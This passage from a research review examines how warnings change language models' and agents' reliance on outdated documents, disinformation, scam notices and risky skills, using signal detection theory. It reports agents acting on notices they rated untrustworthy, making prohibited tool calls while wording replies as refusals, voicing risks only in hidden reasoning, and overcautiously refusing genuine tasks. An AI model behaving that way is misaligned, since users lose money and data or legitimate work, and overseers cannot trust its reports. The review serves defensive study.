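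With no instruction about how to use the document, a Qwen model answered 37 percent of questions wrongly and a Llama model 30 percent. The researchers then added the opposite of a warning, telling the models that if the document "conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation", and the error rates rose to 75 and 66 percent. In each model, 19 more answers became wrong and none improved. Once this instruction was in place, describing the document as the most current made no detectable difference.

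Developers of retrieval systems have good reason to tell a model to rely on its documents, which are often newer than its training data. In the same study, models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 percent of trials. But an instruction to trust the documents may cancel much of the effect of a general warning, and a prompt that contains both leaves it unclear which one applies.

Greater knowledge did not solve the problem. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 percent of the questions correctly without documents, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It had apparently been given the same instruction to follow the document. Some models in the study identified a document as outdated or uncertain and still followed it, so a warning that only makes a model notice a problem may not change its answer.

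Ahmed and colleagues next tested what information a model needs to judge whether a document still applies. They used 50 cases in which the old guidance ended on a clear date. Each model was given the same document twice, once with a question dated before the change and once with a question dated after it. It had to choose the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one.

When the prompt contained only the dates of the document and the question, the models changed their answers very little. This is understandable because an old document may still be correct, and its date does not show when it was replaced. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 cases when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. Models with 7 or 8 billion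 parameters improved less.

Given the statement, the large models kept using the document while it was valid and stopped once it was not, so they were not simply rejecting it whenever they saw the statement. The task was easier than most real ones, though, because the models chose between two answers and one was always right.

Ahmed and colleagues also examined the internal states of the two large models to check that they were using the date. They copied the state for the question's date from a prompt where the document was still valid into one where it was outdated, which moved the models' preference strongly towards the old answer. Doing the same with the document's date had almost no effect.

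A warning that states when a document expired is close to the most specific kind, but somebody has to know the date to write it. For laws, medical guidelines and software, the date is often on record because an official body announces when a new version replaces an old one. A system with these records can also use them to choose which documents the model sees. Ahmed and colleagues tried a simpler version that ranked search results partly by date, and it reduced errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. With wrong dates, it could put outdated documents first. Nobody publishes an expiry date for a planted falsehood, so neither method would help much against an invented claim on a page with a recent date.

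### Explaining why someone might mislead

Enlightenment worked best in the eyewitness studies, and one recent method for language models resembles it. In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) had models consider what an author might be trying to achieve before judging whether an article was disinformation. They worked with professional fact-checkers to define five malicious aims: undermining public institutions, changing political views, weakening international alliances, setting social groups against each other, and promoting anti-scientific ideas.

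Across five models and six collections of texts, this step improved detection by an average of 9 percent over competing methods in English, and by more in other languages. It helped even though the models were only moderately good at recognising the aims. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their scores ranged from 0.32 for recognising the aim of changing political views to 0.74 for that of promoting anti-scientific ideas. Thinking about motives may help mainly because it makes a model read an article as an attempt to persuade.

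Modzelewski and colleagues took the idea from inoculation theory, in which people receive a warning and arguments that prepare them to resist a misleading message. (A later section covers similar messages for agents.) The method only loosely resembles enlightenment, because participants in the eyewitness studies learned the true reason for a falsehood that the experimenters knew was there, while the models had to guess the reason for one that might not exist.

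Unlike most of the tasks in earlier sections, this one required the models to decide whether an article was disinformation, so they were already looking for it. The results do not show whether the models would rely less on a false article while answering some other question. The 5G questions showed that a model can recognise a false claim when asked about it directly and still rely on it in an answer. The five aims also leave out some kinds of planted falsehood, such as an invented blood test or a wrong deadline.

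## Suspicion against discernment: the limit of a general warning

A general warning such as "Some statements in this note may be false" applies equally to every sentence. A model that acts on it may reject a genuine potassium result as well as the invented neurostatin result. Most of the experiments described so far measured only how often readers accepted falsehoods, so a reader who believed nothing would have scored perfectly. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of judgment, shows how the error of accepting falsehoods is related to the error of rejecting truths.

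### Two errors and one criterion

Suppose a reader feels some amount of suspicion about each statement. False statements arouse more suspicion on average, but some truths sound odd and some falsehoods sound ordinary. In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion of true statements follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suspicion of false statements follows the same curve shifted to a mean of d, where d stands for discrimination, the reader's ability to tell false statements from true ones. If d is 0, the curves coincide and the reader cannot distinguish true statements from false ones.

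The reader rejects every statement whose suspicion is above a criterion, c. Write Φ(z) for the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below the value z. The reader's two error rates are then:

False statements accepted = Φ(c − d)

True statements rejected = 1 − Φ(c)

The first formula contains c − d because that is the criterion's position relative to the middle of the curve for false statements.

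A general warning contains no information about any particular statement, so the simplest assumption is that it lowers c, making the reader quicker to reject statements, and leaves d unchanged. If d is 1 and c starts at 1, the reader accepts 50 percent of false statements and rejects 16 percent of true ones. If a warning lowers c to 0, the reader accepts only 16 percent of false statements but rejects 50 percent of true ones. By the formula from the first section, with a baseline of zero, this warning removes 68 percent of the falsehoods' influence. The formula does not count the additional true statements that the reader rejects.

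Lowering c further soon makes a reader reject many true statements. The table shows the proportion of true statements a reader must reject to accept only 5 percent of false ones.

| Discrimination (d) | Criterion needed (c) | True statements rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.6 | 95% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 36% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 9% |

When d is 0, the two error rates always add up to 100 percent, so a warning gains nothing.

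People judging news headlines seem close to the second row. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants in total and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. This figure comes from average ratings, so it is a reasonable guide to the d in the formulas but not an exact match. Participants were also slightly worse at accepting true news than at rejecting false news. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to increase belief in true news than to reduce belief in false news, whereas a general warning reduces belief.

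The trade looks worse still when falsehoods are rare. If 5 of every 100 statements are false and d is 1, lowering c from 1 to 0 prevents the reader from accepting about two falsehoods and makes the reader reject 32 more truths. A developer might still want this if a falsehood could lead to a dangerous treatment and a wrongly rejected truth costs only a phone call to the laboratory. The criterion with the lowest total cost is:

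c = d/2 + ln(K)/d

Here ln is the natural logarithm. K is the number of true statements multiplied by the harm of rejecting one, divided by the number of false statements multiplied by the harm of accepting one. In the example, if both errors are equally harmful, K is 19 and the best c is 3.4, so the reader should believe almost everything, including 99 percent of the falsehoods. If accepting a falsehood is 19 times as harmful as rejecting a truth, K is 1 and the best c is 0.5, which makes both error rates 31 percent. A warning that only lowers c can therefore help a reader who was too trusting, but it will harm a reader whose c was already right.

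A warning can reduce belief in false statements more than belief in true ones by lowering the criterion c, without improving discrimination, d. If d is 2 and c moves from 2 to 1, the reader accepts 34 percentage points fewer falsehoods and only 14 points fewer truths, because a larger share of falsehoods than of truths lies between the old criterion and the new one.

### When a warning can do better

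The limit no longer holds if the warning makes the reader consult knowledge it had but was not using. Suppose an unwarned reader judges statements only by their style, which gives a d of 1. The warning leads the reader to also check each statement against what it knows, and that check alone would give a d of 2. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, combining them optimally gives a d of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. A reader that accepts only 5 percent of falsehoods then rejects 28 percent of truths instead of 74 percent. If the reader knows nothing about the subject, as with an invented deadline, the check adds nothing and d stays at 1.

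GPT-5's response to the warning about invented medical details may be an example, because the model evidently could recognise an unfamiliar term but usually did not act on it. A change in c could also explain the response. With a d of 3, lowering c from 3 to 1.5 cuts accepted falsehoods from 50 to 7 percent and raises rejected truths only from 0.1 to 7 percent. A model that goes along with whatever the user says has a very high c in practice, so a capable model can become much harder to mislead while rejecting few additional truths, even if its discrimination stays the same. We would need GPT-5's error rate on genuine tests to tell these explanations apart.

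The calculation also assumes that the reader applies one criterion to everything. A warning about the free-text box on a form lowers c only where falsehoods are more likely, so it can reduce total errors without improving the reader's judgment of any single statement. People vary their criterion without being told to. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, therefore separate the tendency to accept claims that suit one's own views from discrimination and general trust. Pfänder and Altay found that people were much more sceptical of news that went against their politics than of news that agreed with them, but found no clear difference in how well people told true from false in the two cases.

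A reader may also be able to check a doubtful statement before accepting or rejecting it. A doctor who doubts a test result can phone the laboratory, and an AI agent can run another search. Suspicion then takes some time but need not lead the reader to reject a true statement.

The bell curves are a simplification too. If the planted falsehoods are crude and cluster well away from the truths, a small change in c could catch nearly all of them while rejecting few truths. But attackers have good reason to write falsehoods that look like the true statements around them, which pushes d towards zero. The same reader can therefore have a high d for invented syndromes and a low d for forged invoices.

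### General warnings and true news

General warnings seem to make people doubt true news. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) cites an experiment in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in both true and false headlines. In the same experiment, labels such as "Rated false" on particular headlines did not affect belief in the unlabelled ones. *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust* (Lubag, 2024) reports another study in which warnings and fact-checks made accurate news seem less credible.

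Researchers have far more evidence on prebunks, which combine a forewarning with weakened examples of misinformation and an explanation of what is wrong with them. The best known is *Bad News*, a 15-minute online game in which players pose as fake news publishers and gain followers by using six techniques, including conspiracy theories and emotional language. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about COVID-19. Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing, and concluded that the games had taught them to spot misinformation.

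Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed data from five of these papers, with almost 18,000 participants in total. Players had rated headlines on a seven-point scale, so the researchers could estimate discrimination without assuming bell curves. They treated each point on the scale as a separate criterion, first counting every headline rated 2 or higher as accepted, then every headline rated 3 or higher, and so on. At each step they plotted the proportion of true headlines accepted against the proportion of false ones. The area under the resulting curve measures discrimination, and the position of the points along it shows how trusting the person is.

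Compared with playing Tetris or nothing, the games improved discrimination by 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be chance (p = 0.61). They made people more inclined to rate all headlines as false by 0.41 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The players may have lowered their criterion, c, or they may have learned to notice emotional language and then found it in reputable newspapers too, which would make them more suspicious of true and false headlines alike. The ratings fit both explanations, because moving both curves up has the same effect as moving c down.

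Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, had four teams of students repeat one of the original studies with more true tweets than it had used. In all four repeats, the game reduced belief in true tweets as much, or almost as much, as in false ones.

One large study in India appeared to show a clear improvement in discrimination, but all 1,002 participants judged one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for about half. They found no significant change in discrimination or general suspicion. They also point out that most people encounter more true news than false, so a method that only increases suspicion would probably do harm if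 many people used it.

Supporters of prebunking have since published a larger analysis that reaches the opposite conclusion. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, combined 33 experiments involving 37,025 people and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. The psychologist Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all the data come from the same extended research group, so a shared flaw in the experiments could affect the whole result. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments involving 30,530 people and found that prebunks made people stricter but did not improve discrimination.

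The choice of headlines probably explains part of the disagreement. If the false headlines in a test use the techniques the game teaches, and the true ones do not, players will improve on the test but may not improve on real news. In the first *Bad News* study, the researchers wrote the false headlines themselves, while the true ones reported well-known events that players already rated as highly reliable. Belief in those true headlines was very hard to lower, so any increase in suspicion would look like better discrimination.

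People can learn to recognise a manipulation technique without getting better at judging accuracy. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues tested a video about emotional language in five experiments. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the video helped people to recognise emotional manipulation but not to tell true content from false. People did get better at telling them apart when they were also prompted to think about accuracy before the video, but the prompt alone did not have this effect.

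*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* found that accuracy prompts had no benefit, but financial incentives helped people tell true headlines from false ones without making them stricter. An incentive gives people no new information about the headlines, so the participants must have had some ability they were not using. This is a reason to ask a language model to check each claim against what it knows, as well as to be cautious.

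### Why eyewitnesses lose so little

In eyewitness experiments, warnings do much less harm to memory for accurate details. In their meta-analysis, Blank and Launay also examined memory for control details, which the misleading account had not falsified. Across 16 comparisons from eight papers, a warning raised correct answers about falsified details from 51.5 to 63.3 percent. Correct answers about control details fell from 74.7 to 71.4 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

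The main reason is probably that an eyewitness whom a warning leads to doubt a correct detail in the account can still get the right answer from their original memory. Someone who wrongly doubts a true headline usually has no other source for the answer.

The design of the experiments may also hide some of the loss from warnings. In some studies the account repeated the control details correctly, but in others it described them vaguely or left them out. A warning about the account gives people little reason to doubt a detail that the account never mentioned. Blank and Launay found that the size of the misinformation effect did not differ significantly between the kinds of control detail, but their estimate of the loss combines them all. The loss for details that the account reported correctly could therefore be more than three percentage points.

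A language model is like an eyewitness when it can answer a question without the document. If it wrongly rejects an accurate page about the first US state, it can still answer "Delaware", but if it rejects the only email that contains a deadline, it can't tell the user the deadline.

### Judges with an incomplete record

Few of the experiments on warned models described in earlier sections measured both kinds of error. Kanaan and colleagues measured both for agents acting on notices, and the next section covers their work. For models that judge other models' answers, the best evidence comes from *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, November 2026), which tested whether judges detect when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced.

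The documents were RFCs, the numbered technical documents that set out how the internet works. A new RFC may replace an older one or only update part of it, and the publisher's index records which. For example, RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312 after one month and has the same title. The judge received a question about which document specifies a certain subject as of October 2026, an answer that cited the old RFC, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers removed sentences mentioning the replacement from the abstracts, so the judge usually had to infer the replacement.

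The test used 48 outdated citations, each matched with a correct answer that cited an older RFC that had been updated but not replaced. A judge that suspected every old document would catch all the outdated citations but also wrongly flag all the valid ones. A catch counted only if the judge's stated reason was that the cited RFC had been replaced.

In some versions, the prompt also contained a line from an amendment record, which lists the documents that are no longer in force. The researchers deleted half of the replacements from this record, so it showed 24 of the replaced documents as "in force". Another version warned the judge that the record was incomplete and that a document listed as in force might have been replaced. The table shows the results for those 24 outdated citations and for the 48 valid citations of updated documents.

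| Judge | Outdated citations caught (of 24): texts alone | With record | With record and warning | Valid citations flagged (of 48): texts alone | With record | With record and warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

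Every judge did much worse on the outdated citations with the record than without it, and in most of its misses it raised no objection. Deleting a second random set of entries produced a similar drop. Even when the record contained no false statement and the line truthfully read "no replacement recorded", Gemini caught only 6 of the 24 and GPT-5.5 only 10.

The warning restored 21 of the 22 catches that Gemini had lost, all 14 of GPT-5.5's and 7 of Claude's 8, but only 5 of Gemma's 13. Claude also caught one outdated citation that it had missed with the texts alone, which brought its total back to 17. For Claude and Gemma, the improvement was not quite large enough to rule out chance. The warning was one of the most effective in any of these experiments at increasing catches, but it also brought back false alarms, which for Gemini and GPT-5.5 returned to exactly their level with the texts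 alone. By the formulas above, GPT-5.5's d was 2.7 both without the record and with the record and the warning.

Shah and colleagues also presented the record as an unverified note from an automated tagger. GPT-5.5 then caught 24 outdated citations and flagged 10 valid ones, slightly more of each than with the warning. Gemini caught 18 and flagged 4, fewer of each than with the warning. A shift in each model's criterion for flagging citations would produce this pattern, although the differences are small.

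Shah and colleagues conclude that the warned judges went back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record. They argue that a judge that did weigh them would have had no reason to flag more valid citations, because the record was correct about those documents. But the record listed both the valid citations and the 24 outdated ones as "in force", so the judge could not tell which entries were correct. A judge that learned of the omissions should therefore have trusted the entry less in both cases.

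If half of all replacements are missing from a record, an "in force" entry should only halve the odds that a document has a replacement. If GPT-5.5's criterion was right when it had only the texts, then under the bell-curve model it should have flagged about five valid citations after the warning. It flagged eight, so it may have been slightly too suspicious, but most of its false alarms were unavoidable because the record had unmarked gaps.

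The warning was also more precise than "this record may be wrong". It mentioned only omissions, so the judges could still trust the replacements that the record listed, and they did. With the warning, each of the four judges caught all 24 outdated citations whose replacement was still in the record, compared with 18 to 23 from the texts alone. Across all 48 outdated citations, Gemini caught 46 with the record and warning and 43 with only the texts, with six false alarms in both cases. This small improvement in discrimination came from the information in the record.

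A judge loses less by doubting the record when it can learn more from the texts. In this study the judges seem to have relied heavily on resemblance between documents. When they had only the texts, every valid citation they flagged involved two documents with nearly identical titles. They also missed more replacements when the title had changed, with Claude catching 7 of 15 and Gemma 2 of 15. Resemblance is good evidence that one RFC replaces another, because a replacement usually repeats much of the old abstract. An amendment to a contract may look nothing like the original, so a judge that stopped trusting an incomplete record of contracts would probably miss more amendments and flag more valid citations.

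The false-alarm counts may be somewhat too high. Some of the valid citations that the judges flagged were to a document describing an old version of a protocol, when a newer document described the next version. The publisher still lists the older document as in force, but a reader looking for the protocol's specification might reasonably prefer the newer one.

In a further test, the judges could report that the record and the texts disagreed. Gemini reported a disagreement for 14 of the 24 outdated citations and for only one valid one. It caught fewer outdated citations than with the warning but also raised fewer false alarms, which looks more like a stricter standard of evidence than better discrimination. Such a report is still useful because the person who receives it can look for the missing entry. The other three judges rarely or never used the option.

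In the pilot study, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, nearly as many as the best judges. But it also flagged 43 of 48 when the question asked about a date before the cited document was replaced, when the citation was correct. It was flagging old documents regardless of the date in the question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, one of which showed a correct answer passing, reduced these false alarms to 5 of 48 without reducing the number of outdated citations caught.

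## From doubt to action: warned agents with tools

A judge that flags an outdated citation has finished its task, but an agent that doubts a notice still has to decide whether to follow it. The agent may rate a payment request untrustworthy and pay it anyway. A warning can therefore fail because it doesn't make the agent more suspicious, or because the suspicion doesn't change what the agent does. An experiment that measures only the model's opinion would miss the second failure.

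### Acting on distrusted notices

Kanaan and colleagues measured both opinions and actions in five models. Of their 196 false notices, 79 are requests for payments or login details that look like ordinary scams, such as a message that a bank has locked the reader's account and needs a one-time code. The other 117 concern logistics, such as a changed schedule or location. A model first read a notice and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked outright for the action in the same conversation, and the model could use simulated tools to submit web forms, send payments, send messages and add calendar events. An action counted as harmful only if the tool call was complete and contained the details that would cause the loss. Each false notice was paired with a genuine one, for which acting was the right response.

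With no defence, the models acted on 27 to 99 percent of the false notices they had rated 3 or lower. The researchers then tried a 44-word forewarning. It said that fraud often uses urgent deadlines, account checks and fees, and told the model to verify any such claim through an official channel before acting. They also tested two prebunks of about 200 words, and an unrelated message of similar length to check whether extra text alone had an effect.

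The table shows the percentage of notices each model acted on. The prebunk in the table uses examples that address the reader directly, as the test notices do.

| Model | Distrusted false notices, no defence | False notices, unrelated message | False notices, forewarning | False notices, prebunk | Genuine notices, no defence | Genuine notices, forewarning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
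| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 74 | 53 | 63 | 96 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73 | 87 | 79 | 82 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 99 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67 | 73 | 52 | 57 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 29 | 7 | 11 | 89 | 48 |

Compared with the unrelated message, the forewarning cut harmful actions by about 8 to 21 percentage points in four models and made no significant difference in Qwen3. Neither prebunk beat the forewarning in any model, and the forewarning was clearly better than both in Llama.

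A different kind of example may still help some models. In an earlier experiment with only 20 notices, Gemma 2 27B took the harmful action in 77 percent of trials with no defence, 44 percent with a forewarning, and 23 percent with a forewarning and one worked example of a misleading notice. It still acted on about 90 percent of genuine requests with either defence. But the example made no clear difference to Gemma 2 9B, and Llama did worse with it than with the forewarning alone.

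### Better ratings, fewer actions of every kind

The forewarning and both prebunks improved all five models' ratings. Kanaan and colleagues found that the chance of a model rating a random genuine notice above a random false one rose by 2 to 20 percentage points. Qwen3 kept acting on nearly every false notice even though its ratings improved.

The models' actions show no such improvement in discrimination. With the forewarning, Gemini's rate of harmful actions fell from 29 to 7 percent, but its rate of legitimate actions also fell, from 89 to 48 percent. If we treat each action as accepting a notice, the formulas in the previous section give Gemini a d of 1.8 without the forewarning and 1.4 with it. For Llama, d fell from 1.1 to 0.7. These drops could be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that either model became better at choosing which notices to act on. The forewarning apparently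 made both models stop at a lower level of suspicion.

The forewarning prevented 22 harmful actions by Gemini for every 100 false notices, but it also prevented 41 useful actions for every 100 genuine ones. If one notice in 20 were false, a harmful action would have to do about 35 times as much harm as a missed useful action for the warning to be worthwhile. That might be true of a large payment to a thief, but it is unlikely to be true of a wrong calendar entry.

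Some of this loss may come from the test's design. The forewarning told the models to verify claims before acting, but none of the four tools could look anything up, so a model that followed the advice had to stop. An agent with a search tool or a phone number to call could check a genuine notice and then act on it.

The forewarning also worked better against some notices than others. Gemma 2 27B's rate of harmful actions fell from 34 to 6 percent on payment and login notices, but only from 98 to 82 percent on logistics notices. Gemini never acted on a false payment or login notice, even without the forewarning, but its rate on logistics notices fell from 48 to 12 percent. The two groups of notices differ in both topic and kind of loss, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

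No model had the information to check the logistics claims, so it would be unfair to blame one for not detecting that an office hadn't moved. But Gemini's ratings of these notices averaged only 1.7 out of 7, which evidently reflected suspicion, and it still acted on nearly half of them when it had no defence.

### The pull of a direct request

The user's request is probably a large part of the reason. The request also makes it hard to tell what share of the false notice's influence the forewarning removed. A model asked to submit a form might well submit it without any notice, so the baseline submission rate could be high, and the main experiment did not measure it.

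Kanaan and colleagues did test a less direct request, in which the user forwarded the details and asked the model to handle the message as it thought best. In a set of 391 attacks that included real ones, harmful actions fell to 54 percent of their previous level. Among notices the models had rated 3 or lower, the rate fell from 67 to 27 percent. Gemini's rate of acting on false notices fell from 28 to 1 percent. Legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion, so here too the models became less active without becoming much more selective.

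Making the notices less credible had far less effect. The researchers added spelling mistakes, generic greetings and shouted deadlines to 395 notices, but left the claims and the user's request unchanged. The average rating fell by nearly one point, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Models still acted on 65 percent of the rewritten notices they rated 1 or 2.

A defence that only lowers a notice's credibility therefore can't be expected to prevent many harmful actions. The forewarning may have done better than the scam cues because it also told the models what to do when they had doubts. The prebunks fit this pattern, since they reduced the models' ratings proportionally more than they reduced harmful actions, whereas the forewarning reduced both by about the same proportion.

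The models may sometimes have been right to act despite their doubts. A user who asks for a payment may already have checked the invoice, and an assistant that refuses every request it has doubts about would be irritating to work with. The best response may often be to state the doubt and let the user decide. The scoring did not distinguish models that acted silently from those that also warned the user. But a warning after the payment is of limited use, and few users would want an assistant to submit a one-time code to a site it had just rated 2 out of 7.

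### Asking for a rating as a defence

All the figures in the table come from models that had just rated the notice. When Kanaan and colleagues left out the rating question, the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points. With no other defence, Llama's rate rose from 75 to 98 percent, Gemma 2 27B's from 72 to 97, and Gemini's from 29 to 48. Asking for a rating protected these three models about as well as the forewarning did. The average rise was 27 points for payment and login notices and 7 for logistics.

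A likely reason is that a written rating becomes part of the context, so the model can use it when deciding whether to act. Repeating the rating to the model reduced harmful actions by another 16 points on average, about as much as the forewarning did. Gemma 2 9B responded much better to this reminder than to the forewarning, acting on 56 percent of false notices instead of 79.

The question may also do less damage to genuine tasks. On 204 real attacks, adapted from fact-checked claims and scam text messages, it lowered harmful actions from 92 to 78 percent in Llama and from 94 to 87 percent in Gemma 2 9B. Both models carried out 97.5 percent of genuine requests whether or not they had rated the message. This comparison covers only two models and one run of each, but it looks like a real gain in selectivity. (The same set of attacks serves to test fine-tuned models, which a later section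 covers.)

People rarely ask an assistant for a credibility score before giving it a task, so models in ordinary use are probably easier to mislead than they appear in the table. Kanaan and colleagues tested the forewarning only on models that had given a rating, so we also don't know how well it would work without one. It might prevent more harmful actions, because there would be more to prevent, or it might prevent fewer, if it works mainly by lowering the rating that the model then uses.

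Four of the five models tested are small, open models from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered only once per notice in each condition, so a single percentage in the middle of the range could easily be off by seven points.

### Newer agents on scam websites

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 363 reconstructed scam websites. The user asked for something ordinary, such as a rental booking or a software download. Unlike the logistics notices, every site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step. The rental site's terms, for instance, stated that a $150 deposit to a private owner would not count towards the rent.

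The agents took the final step in 11 to 35 percent of attempts, depending on the model. In 45 percent of these cases, the agent had first named a specific risk. When Wu and colleagues asked the same models whether each site was a scam, the models identified 97 percent of the scam sites, including 95 percent of those that had deceived them. This doesn't prove that the models had recognised the fraud during the task, because a direct question prompts a model to look for it.

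Three of the models were given a one-sentence warning in the user's message, which said that a website might be fraudulent and told the agent to check before paying or giving out information. The deception rate fell by 24 percentage points, from about 25 percent to between 1 and 2 percent, while the task completion rate on 53 legitimate sites fell by only 3 points. With the warning, the agent stopped and warned the user in 130 of the 132 attempts where it had previously named a risk but still been deceived, and in 146 of the 155 where it had been deceived without naming one.

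This is a far better result than Gemini's in the notice experiment, and the visible evidence probably explains much of the difference. The models could already tell nearly all the scam sites from the legitimate ones, so greater caution did little harm. The experiments also used different models and tasks.

It may also have mattered that the warning came from the user, in the same message as the request, because this changed what the user seemed to be authorising. Of the 354 deceived agents that had expressed concern, 317 gave the user's request as their reason for continuing, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. When agents stopped, they often reasoned that the same request did not cover the site's terms. These are the agents' own explanations and may not be the real causes. Still, when Wu and colleagues told the models that payments were real and irreversible,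 deception changed by only one point, so a reminder of the stakes was not enough.

Agents also acted on their doubts more consistently in some kinds of cases than in others. After naming a concern, they still went ahead in 23 percent of cases involving payments, but in under 1 percent of cases involving passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Gemini 3.6 Flash showed a similar split between login or payment notices and logistics. Models may have learned to protect certain kinds of information without learning to act on doubt in general.

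### How often agents act against their own judgement

Models from 2025 were much worse at protecting personal information. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) gave four of these models a user's personal details and sent the models to 91 fake websites. With no guidance, the models submitted critical data such as social security and card numbers in 73 percent of sessions. A one-line privacy reminder lowered this to 62 percent, a phishing checklist to 52, and an instruction to stop and reflect before submitting anything to 49. The effect varied widely between models. The best of the three prompts cut Gemini 3 Flash's rate by 32 points and Llama 4 Scout's by 5.

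Roy and colleagues found that, even with the instruction to reflect, agents that had called a site suspicious still submitted critical data in 36 percent of sessions, compared with 66 percent when they had voiced no suspicion. Agents that voiced suspicion therefore behaved more safely, but a defence that relies on the agent to stop once it has objected would fail about a third of the time.

The gap looks much smaller in *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on risky "skills", packages of instructions and code that anyone can publish for agents to use. These skills are closer to planted commands than to false claims. Across 15 combinations of model and agent software, agents reported a risk and still took the unsafe step in 2 to 8 percent of runs, and took it without reporting any risk in 13 to 49 percent.

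The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues counted an agent as aware of a risk when it reported one to the user. Wu and colleagues could also read the models' reasoning, and in 164 of the 220 cases in which a deceived agent had named a risk, it did so only in its reasoning. Liu and colleagues' measure would count such an agent as unaware, and the user would have no chance to step in.

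Liu and colleagues also tested a written guide to the dangers of skills. When agents read it before starting, unsafe runs fell by 11 to 21 percentage points in four systems, but the agents were overcautious on 22.5 percent of harmless skills. When agents could choose whether to open the guide, unsafe runs fell by only 1 to 4 points; an agent has little reason to open it until it suspects a hidden danger.

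A separate check seems to make better use of a model's judgement than a warning does. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one unreliable website to search agents' results and found that a warning in the prompt was "largely ineffective". Having GPT-4.1 mini screen the results first cut the attacks' success by about half, although the same model was one of the most easily misled when it answered questions itself.

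*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with older models and risky tool use in general. GPT-4o acted safely in 9 percent of test cases with no guidance and 54 percent with a safety prompt. The rate was 72 percent when a second copy of the model reviewed a general description of each proposed action.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because developers do most safety training on conversations, not on tasks with tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a related argument and reports that some models worded their replies as refusals while making the prohibited tool call. If these explanations are right, better judgement alone won't close the gap. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) found that larger models and those that reasoned for longer were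 more susceptible to deceptive web design, such as preselected expensive options. These designs steered agents in over 70 percent of tasks, compared with 31 percent for people.

### Remembering a correction and using it

The gap between judgement and action resembles the continued influence effect. In the warehouse fire experiment, students who remembered the correction still used the paint to explain the fire. Like the agents, they had the right information but did not consistently use it. Some of the same remedies help both students and agents. The minibus experiment used a specific warning against relying on outdated information, and the rating question makes a model judge a notice before acting on it.

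But the students had read a correction, while nobody had told the agents that a notice was false. A rating of 3 out of 7 indicates doubt, and acting despite doubt can be sensible. If missing a real deadline would cause problems and a mistaken calendar entry would not, an agent should probably add the entry even if it thinks the notice is more likely false than true. This reasoning doesn't apply to the students, who gained nothing by mentioning the paint.

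The causes probably differ as well. Students keep the paint in their accounts partly because it explains the fire, whereas paying a false invoice explains nothing. The agent also has a user asking for the payment, and the students had no equivalent. A closer human comparison would be an employee who suspects an invoice but pays it because the manager said to.

Memory is also a much weaker explanation for the agents. A student has to recall the correction while answering, but the model's rating is in its context, a few lines above the request. Even when Kanaan and colleagues repeated the rating to the models, Llama acted on 63 percent of the false notices and Qwen3 on 99 percent.

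## False beliefs learned in training, which a warning may not reach

A warning about documents does not cover a falsehood that a model learned in training. The model produces the false answer in the same way as its true ones, with no page, author or date attached. A warning against such falsehoods has to make the model treat its own recall as unreliable, and the model often has nothing else to check its answer against.

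In several of the earlier experiments, warnings worked because the model had already learned the correct answer, and a false belief learned in training removes that protection. GPT-4o could reject Han and colleagues' paragraph about Virginia because it had learned that Delaware was the first state. If somebody had trained it to answer Virginia, an instruction to use its own knowledge would have led it to the false answer. In terms of signal detection theory, d for that claim could even be negative, because the model would be more likely to flag the true statement than the false one.

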